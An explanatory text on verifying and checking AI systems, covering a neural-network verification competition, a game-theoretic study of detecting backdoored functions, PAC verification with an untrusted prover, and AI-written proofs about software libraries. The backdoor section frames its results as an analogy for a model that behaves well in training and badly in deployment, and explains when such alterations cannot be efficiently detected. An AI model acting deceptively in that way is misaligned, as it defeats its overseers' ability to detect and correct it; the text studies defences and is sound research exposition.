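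Katz and colleagues used a method of this kind on 45 prototype aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 units. Their method splits a unit into two cases only when it has to. They proved, for example, that the networks always report no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never report no conflict when it is close and on a collision course.

### What verifiers work on now

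Those networks are now among the smaller ones in an annual competition for verification tools. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe 13 tools and 3,618 problems involving 553 networks. A selection follows.

| Network's task | Parameters | Property to prove or refute |
|---|---|---|
| Classify small images (vision transformers) | 68,000 to 76,000 | The answer stays the same if every pixel changes by up to 1/255 |
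| Estimate the remaining life of a mechanical component | 60,000 to 262,000 | The estimate stays within a range, or moves in the right direction, when sensor readings change |
| Set the outputs of a power system | 4,000 to 680,000 | The settings break physical and safety limits by no more than a set tolerance |
| Generate pictures of a vehicle at a requested distance | 500,000 to 68 million | The distance in the picture matches the request |
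| Classify large photographs (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | The answer stays the same when chosen pixels change |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The picture generators have up to 68 million parameters, but only five inputs vary. The VGGNet-16 problems range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. The transformers have under 80,000 parameters and classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Their designers kept them to two or three layers because transformers are hard to verify. Each transformer problem had a 100-second limit, and the designers had already removed those that a basic method could easily solve.

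The competition awards 10 points for a correct result and deducts 150 for a wrong one, such as a false proof. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines fast bounds on each unit with case-splitting on the units that remain undecided. The runner-up, vibecheck, was developed over two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

A correct proof may not describe the network exactly as a computer runs it, because many verifiers reason about exact numbers, whereas computers round them. In earlier competitions, the organisers accepted counterexamples that met the stated conditions only approximately, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both would count as right. The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to meet the original conditions exactly. But Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that rounding can still change the verdict when an output is extremely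 close to the limit.

Chinchilla, the language model in the experiments on reading beliefs, is harder to check than VGGNet-16 partly because it has about 500 times as many parameters. Another obstacle is that each property in the table is a set of inequalities between inputs and outputs, and nobody knows how to write honesty in that form. A network that gives every image the same wrong label would pass a test of whether its answers stay the same.

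### Recognising an altered model

Instead of proving that a model behaves well on every input, a developer could try to recognise the rare inputs on which it does not. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game about a class of yes-or-no functions:

1. An attacker chooses a source of inputs and an original function from the class.
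2. The source produces a random input, the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function from the same class. It must differ from the original on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs from the source.
4. A coin toss determines whether the defender receives the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger. The defender has to tell which.

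The defender sees the complete description of the function it receives, but has no copy of the other one to compare it with.

The attacker must choose the original before learning the trigger, because otherwise the defender could fail even on a class with VC dimension 1. Suppose each function in the class returns yes for exactly one number between 1 and a million. If the attacker knew that the trigger was 7, the original could return yes only for 7 and the altered function only for some other random number. Whether given the original or the altered function, the defender would see a function that returns yes for one random number, together with an unrelated input, and could not tell which function it was.

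With unlimited computing time, the defender's success depends almost entirely on d, the class's VC dimension. The lowest achievable probability of failure is proportional to d × ε, up to a maximum of one half, which the defender can achieve by guessing. The defender draws random inputs, labels them with the function it received, and uses a learning algorithm to predict the answer on the suspicious input. It repeats this with fresh inputs and takes a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the function's answer, the defender reports an alteration.

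This works because the altered function almost always gives the same answer as the original. With d = 100 and ε = one in a million, the defender can use a batch of 200,000 inputs for each prediction. On average, at least four in five batches contain no altered answers, and the learner's error rate is low with so many examples. After enough votes, the defender fails at most about 0.15% of the time.

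If ε is 1% instead, the attacker can win half the time. The attacker uses 100 equally common inputs that the class can label in every possible way, chooses their original labels by tossing coins, and reverses the trigger's label. The altered labels are as random as the original ones, so the defender can only guess.

The learning algorithm used in the general result takes exponential time. If a class has an efficient PAC learner, meaning one that runs in polynomial time, the defender can use that learner instead, so the class can also be defended efficiently.

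The converse is false, at least if programs can consult a shared table of random answers. Christiano and colleagues prove this with a class of random functions, any two of which disagree on about half of all inputs. No efficient learner can predict these functions, but defence is trivial because an attacker cannot alter one slightly without leaving the class. Defence remains easy if each function may also have one exception written openly in its description, because the defender can check whether the suspicious input is that exception. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that a similar example exists without the random table, assuming that some functions are hard to invert.

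Decision trees are a more natural case in which defence takes less work than learning. In a decision tree, an input follows a series of yes-or-no questions to a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally common, the probability of reaching a given leaf k questions deep is 2^(−k), so in a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one input in a million needs 30 questions or more. Suppose the altered tree may disagree with the original on at most a 2^(−60) share of inputs. The two trees disagree on every input that follows the trigger's path through both, so those paths must have at least 60 questions in total. The original's path almost certainly has fewer than 30, so the altered tree's path has more than 30. The defender only has to count the questions on the input's path, and is wrong in fewer than one game in a million.

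Christiano and colleagues prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that for general circuits no efficient defender does appreciably better than guessing. Amer and colleagues cite a related result by Ball and colleagues, which shows that an efficient output filter may not exist even where an exact one does.

Requiring the world to be simple or computable does not remove the difficulty, because these circuits are computable and can have short descriptions. The difficulty does go away if the class is required to be efficiently learnable. Finite VC dimension is not enough, since every finite class has it.

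The game is meant as an analogy for a model that behaves well in training and badly when it detects real use. Christiano and colleagues note that the analogy is imperfect, because such a model's bad behaviour need not work for a random trigger. A defence that relies on learning is also unsatisfying, since a similar learning process may have produced the deception. They are more hopeful about methods that examine how a model computes its answer, as the defence for decision trees does. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the circuits in their impossibility proof, though a trained network may be hard to understand in a looser sense. Developers also know how they trained the model, which might make detection feasible.

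### Checking a learned rule with a prover's help

A model's trainer may be able to help other people check the model, even if those people don't trust the trainer. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* and called it PAC verification. An untrusted prover proposes a rule and supplies evidence for it. The verifier has some labelled examples of its own, and must accept good rules and reject bad ones with high probability.

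If a good rule is one that makes almost no errors, the verifier can check a proposed rule on a few hundred random examples, as with labelled outputs, and doesn't need a prover. A prover is useful when the labels are noisy and even the best rule in a class makes many errors. Measuring the proposed rule's error rate still takes few examples, but the verifier must also check that no other rule in the class does much better.

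For example, suppose a rule predicts yes below some cut-off and no above it, and the prover proposes a cut-off of 50. The prover claims that 10% of examples lie below 50 with the label no, and another 10% lie above 50 with the label yes. The proposed rule is wrong on both groups, or 20% of the time. Any higher cut-off also misclassifies the first group, and any lower one also misclassifies the second, so every cut-off has an error rate of at least 10%. By checking the two frequencies, the verifier learns that the proposed rule has at most twice the error rate of the best cut-off, without having to search for that cut-off.

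Verification needs far fewer examples than learning when there are many such lines, each with its own cut-off. With d lines, the class has VC dimension d, and the number of examples needed for learning is at least proportional to d. Goldwasser and colleagues show that verification needs only about √d, up to logarithmic factors and for a fixed accuracy. The guarantee is slightly weaker than for learning, because it allows twice the best error rate plus a small margin.

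Checking a table of frequencies takes less data than estimating one. Suppose a prover claims that a million categories are equally common, but half of them never occur. Among 10,000 random examples, about 50 pairs should share a category if the claim is true, but about 100 will. The verifier can detect the lie after seeing at most 1% of the categories.

Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a class for which verification takes as many examples as learning, up to a logarithmic factor. For another class, the prover must choose which inputs get labeled, while the verifier needs only random examples. In every case, the verifier's examples must come from the same source as the inputs on which people will use the rule, so a prover's help doesn't solve the problem of changing inputs.

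### AI-written proofs about software

A formal proof divides the work in a similar way, since finding it may take years but a small program can check each step. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with the company Theorem, lasting a few weeks, in which the language model Claude wrote proofs about 123 open-source software libraries. Such work used to be rare because it took so much labor. Verifying the seL4 operating-system kernel, for instance, took 20 person-years.

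The starting point was fuzz tests, which run a program on many automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude had to prove that no input would make the test fail. Inputs could be any size up to 64 megabytes, so there were more than 2^500,000,000 of them. A proof can cover them all by showing that some condition holds at the start and that every step preserves it. For example, if a program's position in a list starts within the list and no step can move it outside, the program never reads past the end, however long it runs.

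OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 180 million lines of proof in total. A compiled program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. Nobody has to read these lines or trust Claude, because the proof checker Rocq rejects any invalid step. The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including one in the library libexpat that let some inputs write past the end of a block of memory.

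This doesn't conflict with Rice's theorem, because the project needed proofs only for particular programs and could leave some unproved or change the code first. Claude patched some of the bugs it found, and Anthropic published the specifications of programs it had no proof for.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantees cover 239 test programs rather than every way of using the libraries. They assume a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. Under these conditions, the program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. A library that returned the wrong answer without failing any check would still meet this standard.

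Most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) announced a machine-checked proof about a complete x86 program running under Linux, and believes it is the first such proof to be published. Proving properties of the compiled program removes the need to trust the compiler.

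Anything outside the model can still fail. kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* describes fuzz testing a verified version of the compression library zlib, written in Lean. The testing found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program relies on. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes deciding what to prove and how to model the system.

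For AI safety, such proofs are most useful for the ordinary software around a model. A monitor that blocks bank transfers above $10,000 is a conventional program with a precise specification, and a proof that it never lets one through would hold whatever the model does. The project proved nothing about how a neural network behaves.

### How secure are the cryptographic assumptions?

Unlike the theorems of Turing and Rice, the results on general circuits and efficient filters depend on unproved assumptions. If those assumptions are false, the results may not apply even to the systems they describe.

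The most basic assumption in cryptography is that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are quick to compute but hard to invert on typical outputs. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate, since multiplication is fast and there is no publicly known way to recover the primes efficiently on an ordinary computer. The assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP, which requires only that some problems have hard cases. Cryptography also requires that a program can produce hard cases at random, together with their solutions.

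A weakness in one widely used algorithm would not show that one-way functions don't exist, because other functions might still be hard to invert. Even the algorithm's underlying function might remain hard to invert in the sense that matters for the theorems. Suppose an attack reduces the work of breaking an n-bit key from 2^n steps to 2^(n/2). Breaking a 128-bit key then takes 2^64 steps instead of 2^128, which can be a serious problem for its users. But the work still grows exponentially, and doubling the key's length restores the original security. To refute the general assumption, someone would need efficient ways to invert every candidate. Leonid Levin constructed a single function that is one-way if any function is, so efficiently inverting that one would be enough.

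A successful attack on one algorithm would still be some evidence against the general assumption, because confidence in that assumption comes largely from decades of failed attempts to break particular functions. The evidence would be weak if the attack exploited a quirk of one design, and more worrying if it used a general technique.

The result on general circuits needs a second assumption, that an efficient program can disguise circuits so well that no efficient method can tell apart two disguised circuits with the same behaviour. Christiano and colleagues cite a 2021 construction of such a program by Jain, Lin and Sahai, which relies on other well-studied hardness assumptions. An attack that broke those assumptions could remove the known support for the second assumption even if one-way functions still exist.

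If P = NP, both the hardness of verifying networks and the result on general circuits would disappear. A program could quickly find a small circuit that fits any set of examples, so general circuits would be efficiently learnable, and the defender could use that learner to recognise alterations. If P ≠ NP but one-way functions did not exist, the proof for circuits would fail, but the defender would not necessarily have a method that succeeds against every attacker.
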